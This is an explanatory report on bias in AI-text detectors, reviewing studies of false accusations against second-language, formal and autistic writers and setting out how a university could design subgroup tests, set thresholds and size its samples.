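Evaluators can check a scoring engine against more human ratings, but they cannot determine who or what wrote a text by rereading it. Researchers can measure an AI-text detector's false positive rate by testing it on texts that people certainly wrote, usually because the texts predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. These studies have found very large differences between groups of writers for some detectors and almost none for others. Most of the studies tested open detectors, which anyone can download, so their results may not apply to the commercial products that universities buy.

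### How a detector reaches its verdict

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model reads the text and gives a probability to each word, based on the words before it. If the n words the writer chose had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A text has a perplexity of 4 if each of its words had a probability of 0.25, and 20 if each had a probability of 0.05. Language models mostly choose likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. The simplest detectors flag any text whose perplexity is low enough.

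The strength of the evidence that an AI wrote a sentence should depend on the probability that an AI would write it divided by the probability that a person would. A stock phrase such as "the results of this study suggest that" is likely from either, so the ratio is close to 1 and the phrase is almost no evidence. A detector that uses only perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to a language model, ignores the probability that a person would write the sentence. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, identifies this as the reason such detectors flag careful, formal human writing.

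Some newer detectors, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, correct for this by comparing a text's predictability with a benchmark, such as the predictability of other wordings or the results from a second language model. Smirnov measured how often each method rated a formal human text as more machine-like than an informal one. A method unaffected by formality would do so half the time. One simple measure of predictability did so 91 per cent of the time, Binoculars 45 per cent and Fast-DetectGPT 33 per cent.

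Other detectors are classifiers made by fine-tuning a language model on texts labelled as human or AI. The model learns whatever separates the two collections, which may have little to do with authorship. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) reports that in a set of 1,882 Russian documents, a label for each document's source was typically enough to separate human from AI texts perfectly. A classifier that learns traces of its sources could misclassify the work of any group of writers who are rare in the human collection.

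### Seven detectors and 91 TOEFL essays

The best-known evidence of bias comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested seven detectors, including the commercial products GPTZero and Originality.ai, on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese online forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors flagged an average of 61.3 per cent of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, according to Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors 'biased against non-native English speakers'* (2023), and about 5 per cent of the American essays.

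All seven detectors flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of them, or nearly 98 per cent. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, wrongly attributes the 98 per cent figure to a single detector, which makes the result look even worse than it was. The figure is still relevant to a teacher who tries one detector after another until one flags the essay.

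To test whether limited vocabulary was the cause, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices sound more like a native speaker's. The average flag rate fell from 61 to 12 per cent. This is good evidence that the detectors were responding to wording, because they flagged the essays less even though the essays now contained AI-written text. The reverse experiment is weaker evidence. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays' vocabulary, the flag rate rose from 5 to 57 per cent, but these flags were not simply errors, because ChatGPT had rewritten the essays.

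The sample is small, but a gap of 56 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. The comparison group is a bigger problem. TOEFL candidates are typically applying to universities, while eighth-graders are about 13 years old, and the two groups answered different questions. The eighth-graders' odd phrasing and spelling mistakes may have made their essays unusually hard to predict. The TOEFL essays came from a forum for test takers and may contain more memorised phrases than most. The study found that these detectors failed badly on one set of essays by second-language writers, but it cannot show how much of the gap was due to the writers' first language.

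Liang and colleagues also compared writers doing the same kind of work, using 1,574 accepted papers from a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline was two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity. The difference remained after they controlled for reviewers' ratings, but it was only moderately significant (p ≈ 0.03). They did not report how often detectors flagged these abstracts.

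*The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review about medical students, reports a median false positive rate across six experiments of 55.7 per cent for non-native speakers and 3.2 per cent for native speakers. It concludes that a non-native speaker is about 17 times more likely to face a false accusation. That ratio describes the detectors in those experiments and should not be applied to other products or later versions.

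In contrast, Jiang, Hao, Fauss and Li (2024) at ETS found no bias against non-native speakers in detectors they built specifically for GRE essays. The detectors identified ChatGPT's essays with close to 100 per cent accuracy. A standardised test is an unusually easy setting for detection because everyone answers known questions within a fixed time, and the testing company has many genuine answers from both native and non-native speakers. The study shows that a detector need not be biased against second-language writers, but a university's detector has to handle assignments that its developer has never seen.

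### Sixteen detectors and 41,743 school essays

Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, which appeared at a major computational linguistics conference in July 2026. They combined three public collections of essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 essays by English learners, and ran 16 openly available detection systems on them. Several of the systems were versions of the same detector with different training data or a different underlying model.

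For each system, the researchers used a regression to predict errors from the student's gender, race or ethnicity, English-learner status and economic status, and from the essay's length and perplexity. Sixteen systems and four student attributes gave 64 possible effects. The researchers looked mainly for effects that were statistically significant and accounted for at least 5 per cent of what the regression could explain. Only 12 met both conditions.

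| Attribute | Systems with a notable effect | Whose essays they flagged more |
|---|---|---|
| English-learner status | 4 | English learners, for all four |
| Economic status | 5 | Disadvantaged students for two, other students for three |
| Race or ethnicity | 2 | Non-White students for one, White students for one |
| Gender | 1 | Girls |

Among the larger effects, only those for English learners are all in the same direction. Counting all significant effects, whatever their size, ten systems flagged English learners more often and two flagged them less often. The result for economic status is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because the three systems that flagged better-off students more often are all versions of one detector, BiScope.

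Many of the 16 systems were too inaccurate to use. Stowe and colleagues measured accuracy by the chance that a system gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Six systems scored below 0.5. These six included two of the four systems with a notable effect against English learners, and the other two scored 0.67 and 0.81. The three most accurate systems, Desklib (0.99), Glimpse (0.95) and Binoculars (0.91), had no notable effect on any attribute. Across all 16, the more accurate systems tended to show less bias, though the correlation was moderate (−0.49).

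The thresholds also differ from those a university would choose. Stowe and colleagues set each system's threshold so that it missed AI texts at the same rate as it flagged human ones. The published accuracy figures imply that, at this threshold, Ghostbuster flagged about 34 per cent of human essays in one test set, Binoculars about 12 per cent and Desklib about 2 per cent. A university that wants few false accusations would set a much stricter threshold, and the gap between groups could be quite different. Suppose detector scores follow a bell curve and English learners' scores are 0.2 standard deviations higher than other students'. A threshold that flags 34 per cent of other students' essays flags about 42 per cent of English learners', which is 1.2 times the rate. A threshold that flags 1 per cent of other students' essays flags about 1.7 per cent of English learners', so the gap in percentage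 points is smaller but the relative risk rises to 1.7.

Controlling for perplexity can hide a detector's bias against English learners. If English learners write more predictable prose, and the detector flags predictable prose, then the bias operates through perplexity. A regression that holds perplexity constant tests whether the detector treats English learners differently from other students whose essays are equally predictable. It could show no difference even if the detector wrongly flagged twice as many English learners. The comparison helps a developer find the cause of a bias, but it does not help a student who has been accused.

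The paper also gives the gaps without this control. English learners had higher average scores on 12 of the 16 systems, but the gap exceeded 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale for only three of them. So the control did not hide a large bias in most systems. It could even make a bias appear, as with a detector called RADAR, where English learners' average was slightly lower than other students' but the regression showed a significant effect against them.

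### Non-White English learners and human judges

Stowe and colleagues then divided the students into 16 groups by combining all four attributes. Seven systems flagged non-White English learners significantly more often than other students, but only one flagged White English learners significantly more often. The researchers conclude that race matters much more than the first analysis suggested.

This may be right, but a count of significant results is a poor way to compare groups of such different sizes. The data included 9,443 essays by non-White English learners and 1,221 by White ones. Because White English learners wrote only about an eighth as many essays, their gap would have to be nearly three times as large to reach significance. Many of the English learners' essays came from a single collection, ELLIPSE, whose writers are all English learners and 93 per cent non-White. The regression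 did not control for the collection or the essay question, so some systems may have been reacting to the topics in ELLIPSE.

With finer categories, most systems flagged essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students more often than average and essays by Black students less often. Differences for American Indian and Alaska Native students were not significant, but the sample had only 208 of their essays. Stowe and colleagues rightly warn against reading that result as proof of fairness.

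They also asked three professionals with experience of detecting AI-made media to judge 800 texts, half by students and half by a language model. Their accuracy ranged from 0.449 to 0.526, no better than chance. The judges showed no significant bias, but the test was too small to detect one reliably. Each judge saw about 130 human texts, so the difference between two equal groups has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. One judge's results differed by 18 points between better-off and disadvantaged students, which was still not significant under the paper's strict criterion. The study is good evidence that people cannot reliably check a detector's verdict by reading the text, but it does little to show that they would be fairer than the detector.

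### A benchmark with an unclear measure

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) covers many more kinds of writer, with 208,166 human texts from 41 groups defined by characteristics such as ethnicity, disability, age and dialect. Each text is paired with an AI version. The researchers, who work for Superhuman, the company behind the writing assistant Grammarly, tested four open detectors at their default thresholds and reported low recall for some under-represented groups.

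Recall is the share of one class of texts that a detector identifies correctly. Low recall for AI texts means that the detector misses many of them, whereas low recall for human texts means that it wrongly flags many of them. Basu and colleagues say that they evaluated only human texts and that low recall puts human writers at risk. But they also report precision, the share of a detector's verdicts for a class that are correct, and most of the values are well below 1. If they had tested only human texts, every "human" verdict would have been correct, and precision for that class would be exactly 1. The calculations must therefore have included AI texts, and the paper does not make clear which class the figures describe.

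The false positive rates depend heavily on whether the recall and precision in these tables describe human texts or AI texts. Desklib's recall was 0.77 for English learners and 0.85 for other students, and its precision was 0.97 and 0.99 respectively. If these figures describe human texts, Desklib wrongly flagged 23 per cent of English learners' essays and 15 per cent of other students'. If they describe AI texts, and there were equal numbers of human and AI texts, it wrongly flagged only about 2 per cent and 1 per cent. For another detector, ZipPy, the figures for blog posts could mean that it flagged nearly all the human posts or almost none. Desklib's low error rate in Stowe and colleagues' test set fits better with the AI-text reading, but that test used different texts and a different threshold. The tables are not a sound basis for ranking groups by risk until someone recalculates the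 false positive rates from the raw results.

### Why polished prose can also attract flags

Both limited vocabulary and polish make writing predictable. Waked, Abdelsalam and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of falsely detecting AI-generated text on academic assessment*, ran several detectors on handwritten exams from a university writing course. Handwritten exams suit this test because students have little chance to use AI in them. Exams with higher grades had more false detections. Formulaic genres carry a similar risk. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* describes a 2023 study in which detectors falsely flagged literature reviews more often than other parts of academic papers.

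Smirnov found the same pattern in trained classifiers. At its default threshold, one detector flagged 70 per cent of formal student essays by native speakers and 33.5 per cent of New York Times articles. At a stricter threshold, it flagged only 1 per cent of the human texts in a reference collection but still flagged 40 per cent of the student essays. A detector with an overall false positive rate of 1 per cent can therefore have a much higher rate on a style of writing that the reference collection lacks. At another threshold, chosen to catch 90 per cent of AI texts similar to its training data, the same detector flagged only 5.5 per cent of the essays.

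In these tests, second-language writers fared better than formal native writers, the reverse of what Liang and colleagues found. But in both studies, changing how predictable the essays were changed the detectors' results. When Smirnov corrected the grammar in second-language essays, which makes them more predictable, their detector scores rose by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times as much as for writing that was already fluent. When Liang and colleagues enriched the vocabulary, which makes essays less predictable, the detectors flagged fewer of them. A group's risk of being wrongly flagged depends on how its members write and how the detector responds to that style, so the label "non-native" is only a rough guide to that risk.

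Smirnov goes further and argues that the problem cannot be removed from a detector that has to recognise text from new AI models. Predictability is the signal that carries over to unfamiliar models, but it also leads detectors to flag formal human writing. One detector had to flag 69 per cent of formal human writing to catch 90 per cent of texts from models it had not been trained on. Smirnov tried six kinds of repair, and with one exception they left the problem unsolved, made detection worse or moved the errors to other writers. The exception was to train explicitly on formal human writing, which requires labelled examples from every population of writers. This exception matters because a company with enough money can collect such examples.

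### What editing does to a detector's verdict

Comparisons between groups of writers mix the effect of language with the effects of topic, subject and experience. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoids this by comparing each document with an edited version that has the same author and content. The paper uses 135,389 documents by second-language writers, obtained from a company that employs native speakers to correct academic English. The table shows results for some of the 13 open detectors tested, using documents from 2018 to 2022.

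| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank (predictability only) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa (trained classifier) | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR (trained classifier) | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (predictability against a benchmark) | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE (trained classifier) | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars (predictability against a benchmark) | 0.0% | 0.1% |

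The same corrections raised the AI-likelihood scores from Fast-DetectGPT and lowered those from MAGE. A student who pays for help with grammar could therefore raise or lower the chance of being falsely accused, depending on which detector the university uses. Heavier editing generally shifted the scores more, but the amount of editing explained only a small part of the variation.

The extreme rates in the table reflect the choice of threshold more than differences between writers. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, even for methods where 0.5 has no particular meaning. A detector that flags every document is unusable at that threshold, but it is not biased against any group. The study also included no documents by native speakers, so it cannot show whether detectors make more errors on second-language writers than on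 others. Without AI texts, it also cannot show whether Binoculars avoids false positives only because it flags almost nothing.

False positives are harder to define when people edit their writing with AI tools. In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, researchers had language models improve abstracts that people had written. On average, GPTZero gave the edited abstracts a 20 per cent probability of being AI-generated when ChatGPT o1 had edited them and 56 per cent when Gemini 2.0 Pro had. Flagging such a text is an error if the university allows students to correct their English with AI, but may be correct if the university forbids it. Second-language writers may have the most reason to use that help.

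### Autistic writers and the effect of the task

Autistic students and academics have reported false accusations that they attribute to their formal or repetitive style. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested a detector on 59,947 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums about personal experiences. The detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from its GPT-2 model, flagged 1.9 per cent of posts from the autism forums and 1.5 per cent of the others. When the researchers cut about 33,000 longer posts to 300 words each, the rates were 1.7 and 1.2 per cent.

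The differences are statistically significant but small, at four or five extra false flags per 1,000 posts. Predictability does not explain them, because the two sets of posts had almost the same average perplexity. Some people on the autism forums are not autistic, and some on the general forums are, which would tend to hide part of a real difference. But the forums also differ in topic, and the detector may have responded to that. The detector is too old to represent current products, so the study gives a reason to test current detectors on autistic writers but does not show how they would perform.

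Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 survey in which 10 per cent of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this at twice the rate of White and Latino teenagers. Detector bias may not explain the difference, since the systems that Stowe and colleagues tested tended to flag Black students' essays less often than average. Teachers also decide whose work to check and whose explanation to believe, and testing the software alone would not reveal bias in those decisions.

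The instructions for a writing assignment can change a detector's verdict. Kirichenko gave four language models the same 45 writing tasks, but varied the instructions from a neutral specification to a request to avoid typical features of AI writing. When the instructions changed, three of the four scoring methods rated the texts as less machine-like, while the fourth, a language model acting as judge, rated them as more machine-like. In one case, removing only the formatting marks for emphasis changed a confident verdict of "machine" to "human".

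This experiment varied the instructions only for AI texts, so it did not measure the false positive rate for people who write under rigid rules. But it suggests that differences in assignments could also explain gaps between groups. If English learners get more assignments with a fixed template, a detector could flag them more often because of the template, and it would treat anyone else who used it the same way. English learners would still face more accusations, but the university could reduce those accusations by changing the assignments.

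### What the tests of commercial detectors leave open

Commercial detectors now make far fewer errors than most open ones. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial products and an open detector on 1,992 human passages written before 2020. In each of six genres, Pangram flagged at most 0.75 per cent of the passages as AI-written, Originality.ai at most 2.2 per cent and GPTZero at most 2.4 per cent. The open detector, based on the language model RoBERTa, flagged between 31 and 78 per cent.

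Jabarian and Imas tested the detectors under favourable conditions. They chose the best threshold for each detector and genre, then measured errors on the same passages they had used to choose it. Pangram's threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels, whereas a university would normally use one threshold for all texts. The genres were news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of customer review, and did not include student essays.

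A test by the research group Epoch AI avoids the problem of tuned thresholds by using each product's own verdict at its default setting. According to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages from blogs, fiction and scientific writing, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8 per cent. All the passages were written before ChatGPT was released.

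Neither test reports results by first language, disability or any other characteristic of the writers, and a small group can have a much higher false positive rate than the overall one. Suppose 25 of the 495 passages came from second-language writers. If a detector flagged none of the 25, its actual false positive rate for such writers could still be as high as 11 per cent. Turnitin's detector is common in universities. In its own evaluation of the detector, the company says it found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words.

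There is solid evidence that error rates vary greatly among open detectors and that many of them flag English learners more often than other writers. The gap is usually small, and for the most accurate detectors it is close to zero on American school essays. There is also strong evidence that several open detectors flag formal prose too often.

The worst results for second-language writers come from versions of commercial detectors sold in March 2023. Two newer independent tests found low overall error rates on published and online writing, but they did not compare groups of writers. Neither the older results nor the newer tests show whether the current versions of GPTZero and Originality.ai make more errors on second-language writers' work.

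## Designing a subgroup test for a detector

A university will probably have to run its own test to find out how a current detector performs on its own students' writing. It can borrow most of the procedure from automated scoring. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) makes the same connection and proposes a five-step audit. The university collects texts that students certainly wrote, grouped by characteristics such as first language and degree programme. It runs the detector on them, reports each group's false positive rate next to the share of AI texts the detector catches, repeats this for each type of assignment, and sets separate thresholds where the results differ. Garland writes that scoring frameworks require "evidence of subgroup-invariant performance", but this overstates what Williamson and colleagues asked for, since they treated a gap between groups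 as a reason to investigate.

| Step | Scoring engine | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Chosen for the stakes, past treatment and reasons to expect errors | The same, plus groups that write in a distinctive style |
| Sample | Responses not used to build the engine | Texts not used to build the detector or set its threshold |
| Criterion | Human ratings | Who wrote the text, known from how it was produced |
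| Main measure | Gap between average machine and human scores | False positive rate at the operating threshold |
| Uncertainty | An interval for every group | The same |
| Limit | Agreed before anyone sees results | The same, but for an error rate |
| Monitoring | New human ratings of current responses | Repeated tests on texts of known authorship |

Some detectors flag formal or formulaic prose too often, so a university should compare results across disciplines as well as first languages. It should also include students who dictate their work or use grammar software.

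The plan for testing a detector can be fixed in advance, as it is for automated scoring. Kirichenko registered the hypotheses and analysis rules before computing any results, and published later changes with dates and reasons. A university could do the same on its own website.

Monitoring is harder, because a university does not know who wrote its current coursework and so cannot tell why one group's flags have increased. Verdicts from misconduct hearings do not reliably establish who wrote a text, because the flag may have influenced them. The university can keep a bank of texts known to be written by people and rerun the detector on them after every update. It also needs fresh AI texts, since *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) argues that screening gets worse as new language models replace old ones.

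### Finding texts that people certainly wrote

A panel of readers cannot establish authorship by voting, because authorship is a fact about the past, whereas a true score is an average of ratings. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each. The chance that an officer rated an AI essay as more AI-like than a human one was 0.70, where guessing would give 0.50. The essays were labeled AI or human by GPTZero, so this figure measures the officers' agreement with GPTZero rather than with the essays' true authorship.

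The sample must therefore consist of texts whose origin is known from the circumstances in which they were written. One source is work that students wrote before language models were widely available. Isley and colleagues had nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme, about half submitted before or just as ChatGPT appeared. Applicants answered largely the same essay questions throughout, and the programme had records of their nationality and language tests. This archive is close to ideal because the old essays differ from the new ones in little except date.

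Old texts have several drawbacks:

- **Writing changes.** *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) warns that human writing from before 2022 is less and less like current human writing. Park and colleagues found a possible sign of this. Professional editing lowered one detector's scores by an average of 0.13 in documents from 2018 to 2022, but by only 0.03 in documents from 2023 to 2025. Authors may have changed how they write, or AI tools may already have polished the later drafts.
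- **Language models may have seen the texts.** *LatestEval* (2023) explains that models find text from their training data unusually predictable, which can make it look machine-written. As an extreme case, *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) mentions that several detectors flagged the US Constitution. A test on famous or widely copied texts can overstate the false positive rate.
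- **The detector may have seen them too.** If its developers trained it on the same texts with the label "human", the test will understate the false positive rate. A university whose vendor also checks essays for plagiarism should ask whether the vendor used them for training.

The other source is supervised writing, in which students write on locked-down computers while someone watches. These texts are current and cannot be in the detector's training data. But students working under time pressure, without sources or a second draft, write shorter and rougher prose than they do at home, so the detector's error rate may differ from its rate on coursework. Supervised sessions are also expensive, and the students who volunteer may not be typical. A sensible plan is to use archived essays for the main test and a smaller supervised sample to check whether the results hold for current students.

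Ordinary coursework from after 2022 is not a reliable source of human-written texts for the test, even if students wrote nearly all of it themselves. Suppose 1 per cent of the texts labelled human are AI-written and the detector catches 80 per cent of those. A detector with a true false positive rate of 1 per cent will then appear to have a rate of about 1.8 per cent (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 80). If one group's sample contains a larger share of these mislabelled texts than another's, the test will show a gap in false positive rates even when the true rates are equal.

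The texts should also match the university's own language and assignments. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested popular open detectors on Kazakh, and one of them, Desklib, flagged 80 per cent of human-written essays. In another test, Desklib flagged roughly 2 per cent of American school essays. *Spotlights and Blindspots* (Stowe and Patil, 2026) compared detectors on seven English test sets and three collections of creative human writing, and found that the detectors' ranking varied greatly with the texts and the measure used.

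Isley and colleagues stripped formatting marks, headers and essay questions from the application essays before their analysis. This changed the detector's label for 1,015 essays, or 2.7 per cent, and 865 of these went from AI to not AI. A test on cleaned text would therefore mislead the university if it plans to upload students' files as they are.

### When a person and an AI model share the writing

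So far the test assumes that either a person or an AI model wrote each text. Many students write partly with AI, and nobody has settled how to classify those texts. According to *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a verdict of "98% AI-generated" could refer to the probability that AI generated the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the proportion of the text that looks AI-like. An evaluator cannot count errors without knowing which of these the detector is supposed to estimate.

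Researchers often narrow the definition to avoid the problem. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) considers only text a model produces in response to ordinary prompts. Garland uses two categories, human and AI, but concedes that a student who brainstorms with AI and then writes alone does not fit neatly into either.

A detector's error rate can depend heavily on how the test defines an error. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), researchers had AI lightly edit abstracts that people wrote between 2013 and 2015. Pangram flagged 64 per cent of the edited abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38 per cent. These flags are all errors if the university allows AI proofreading, but they are correct if it bans all use of AI.

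Some products have a third label, "mixed", which can also be wrong. In the applications from before ChatGPT, Isley and colleagues found that Pangram labelled at least one essay as AI-written for an average of 0.3 per cent of applicants. When they also counted "mixed" labels, the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent, depending on the year. A university that treats "mixed" as grounds for an accusation has to test that label too.

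Until there is an agreed definition of AI-written text, the main test should use only texts written without AI, since flagging one of those is an error under any policy. A second test can use human texts that an AI model has edited to different degrees, as *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) did. The university should report the flag rate for each degree of editing and count a flag as an error only if its own rules allow that kind of help.

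### Why the 0.10 limit does not work for detectors

A detector's score has consequences only when it exceeds the operating threshold, whereas a scoring engine's output goes straight into everyone's result. The number of human texts above the threshold depends on the upper end of the score distribution, and the average is a poor guide to that part. Applying the usual SMD limit of 0.10 to groups' average detector scores on human texts would be easy, but it could miss differences in how often each group's texts exceed the threshold.

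Suppose detector scores for human texts follow a bell curve, and the threshold flags 1 per cent of most students' texts. The threshold is then 2.326 standard deviations above the average. For a group whose average is d standard deviations higher and whose scores are s times as spread out,

false positive rate = 1 − Φ((2.326 − d) / s)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. The table also shows the results for a stricter threshold, which flags 0.1 per cent of most students' texts.

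| Group's scores compared with other students' | Flagged at the 1% threshold | Flagged at the 0.1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| Average 0.10 higher | 1.3% | 0.14% |
| Average 0.5 higher | 3.4% | 0.48% |
| Same average, 1.2 times the spread | 2.6% | 0.50% |

The group in the last row has an SMD of zero, so it would pass any limit on averages, yet its members face more than twice the usual risk of a false flag. A group can even have a lower average score than other students and still be flagged more often. If its average is 0.2 standard deviations lower but its scores are 1.3 times as spread out, the detector flags 2.6 per cent of its texts at the first threshold.

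A wider spread is a realistic problem because many detectors average a statistic over all the words in a text, and averages of fewer words vary more. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, calculate that if human texts have the same average score at every length, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of texts of a given length will flag 5 per cent of texts half as long and 12 per cent of texts a quarter as long. They also tested real detectors with a threshold intended to flag 5 per cent of human texts of 200 tokens (words or parts of words). Binoculars flagged 17 per cent of 50-token texts and 29 per cent of 10-token texts. A simpler detector flagged only 1 per cent of the shortest texts, because its average score for human writing fell with length. A group that writes short answers could therefore face a higher or lower risk of being wrongly flagged, depending on the detector.

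The bell curve is only an illustration, and a real test should count the human texts that the detector flags. When Janga and Zhan used a fitted bell curve to set a 5 per cent threshold for Binoculars, the detector flagged between 1.1 and 3.2 per cent of human texts.

False positives have to be counted at the threshold the university will use, because a vendor's subgroup results at one threshold are a poor guide to results at another. *Who Writes What* (2025) lists false positive rates for several open detectors at four thresholds. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23 per cent of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 1.7 per cent at 0.95. For GLTR, another open detector, the same change reduced the rate from 99 to 0.05 per cent.

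A university that can choose the threshold should set it on one sample of human texts and measure the false positive rate on another. *CrisisFake* (2026) follows this rule, freezing its thresholds before applying them to the evaluation data. A common way to set one is to rank the new text among the known human ones:

p = (1 + number of known human texts that score at least as high) / (number of known human texts + 1)

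The university flags a text if p is at most 0.01. If 7 of the 999 known human texts score at least as high as an essay, the essay's p is (7 + 1) / 1,000 = 0.008, so the university flags it. Statisticians call this conformal prediction. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) uses it to keep the false positive rate below a chosen figure without assuming that scores follow a bell curve, as long as new human texts resemble the known ones.

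That guarantee covers the mixture of texts as a whole, not each group within it. In Janga and Zhan's test, a threshold set at 5 per cent for a mixture of sources flagged 13 per cent of 50-token passages from Wikipedia and under 1 per cent of news passages. The same could happen with first- and second-language writers, so even a well-calibrated threshold needs a subgroup test.

The evaluator should also count errors for the whole procedure. If staff check each text with three detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, between 1 and 3 per cent of human texts will receive at least one false flag, depending on how often the detectors wrongly flag the same texts.

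### How many texts each group needs

A detector with a true false positive rate of 1 per cent has a 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495 chance of flagging none of 299 human texts. Zero flags in 299 texts therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 per cent. The same conclusion requires 473 texts if one is flagged and 628 if two are. When there are no flags, the evaluator can approximate the upper limit on the rate by dividing 3 by the number of texts, so zero flags in 150 texts shows only that the rate is below about 2 per cent.

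A sample of 299 is a minimum, and many good detectors would fail a test that small. A detector with a true rate of 0.5 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of flagging none of the 299 texts. The university needs roughly 2,000 texts from the group to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that such a detector's rate is below 1 per cent.

Comparing two groups takes even more. For true rates p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, the number of texts per group that gives an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant difference is about

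n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

| False positive rates to tell apart | Texts needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 1.3% | 20,000 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 3.4% | 590 |
| 1% and 5% | 280 |

These samples are much larger than the few hundred responses that can reveal a gap in average scores, because almost all the texts go unflagged and add little information. If the comparison group is large enough that its rate is known almost exactly, about 1,200 texts from the smaller group are enough to distinguish a rate of 2 per cent from one of 1 per cent. Few universities could collect 20,000 texts from a minority group, so in practice a test cannot rule out a gap as small as 0.3 percentage points.

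Isley and colleagues report no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants or people who had taken an English test more often than others. This is encouraging, but their published error margins imply that the detector wrongly flagged only about 30 applicants in the three years before ChatGPT. If half the applicants were international and their true false-positive rate was twice everyone else's, a comparison based on 30 cases would probably miss the difference.

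All these figures are calculated for one text per writer. Several texts from one writer contain less information than the same number from different writers, so if the university uses more than one per writer, it should calculate intervals by resampling writers and keeping each writer's texts together. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) uses the same method for texts that share a source.

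### From false positive rates to accusations

How likely a flag is to be right depends on how many students use AI as well as on the detector. Suppose students submit 1,000 texts, AI wrote 10 per cent of them, and the detector catches 80 per cent of those.

| False positive rate | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 90% |
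| 2% | 80 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 82% |
| 3% | 80 of 100 | 27 of 900 | 75% |

At a false positive rate of 3 per cent, one accusation in four would be false if staff acted on every flag. In a course where only 2 per cent of texts are AI-written, 62 per cent of flags would be correct at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and 35 per cent at a rate of 3 per cent.

The share of flags that are correct is a poor way to compare groups, because it can be the same for two groups with different false positive rates. Suppose AI wrote 10 per cent of group A's texts and 25 per cent of group B's, and the detector catches 80 per cent of the AI texts in each group. Its false positive rate is 1 per cent for A and 3 per cent for B. Out of 1,000 texts from group B, it correctly flags 200 and wrongly flags 22 or 23, so about 90 per cent of its flags are correct, the same as for group A. Yet a member of group B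 who writes without AI is three times as likely to be flagged as a member of group A who does the same. Differences in AI use of this size are plausible. In the 2025 applications that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69 per cent of international applicants and 39 per cent of domestic ones.

The risk of a false flag also grows with each piece of work a student submits. In the applications from before ChatGPT, GPTZero's strictest setting flagged 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of essays, but 0.5 to 1.4 per cent of applicants, because each applicant submitted several essays. A student who submits 40 assignments during a degree, each with a 1 per cent risk, has a 33 per cent chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. At a 3 per cent risk, the chance is 70 per cent. If the errors are not independent, fewer students will get false flags, but some of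 them will get several. Staff may then take the second flag as confirmation of the first, even though the same writing habit caused both.

### What to match, and when matching hides the harm

A fair comparison needs texts that students wrote under similar conditions. If the second-language writers in a sample are all engineers writing lab reports, and the first-language writers are all historians writing essays, a gap in false positives might come from the subject rather than the writers' language background. The evaluator can match the groups on the assignment, the time allowed, the permitted sources and the file format. One simple method is to compare the groups within each assignment and average the gaps.

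Matching on features of the prose itself can hide the harm, as it could when Stowe and colleagues controlled for perplexity. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 3 per cent of highly predictable texts and 0.5 per cent of others, whoever wrote them. If 60 per cent of second-language writers' texts are highly predictable, and 20 per cent of other students' are, the false positive rates are

second-language writers: 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 2.0%

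other students: 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.0%

An evaluator who matched the texts on predictability would find no gap, even though second-language writers are twice as likely to be falsely accused.

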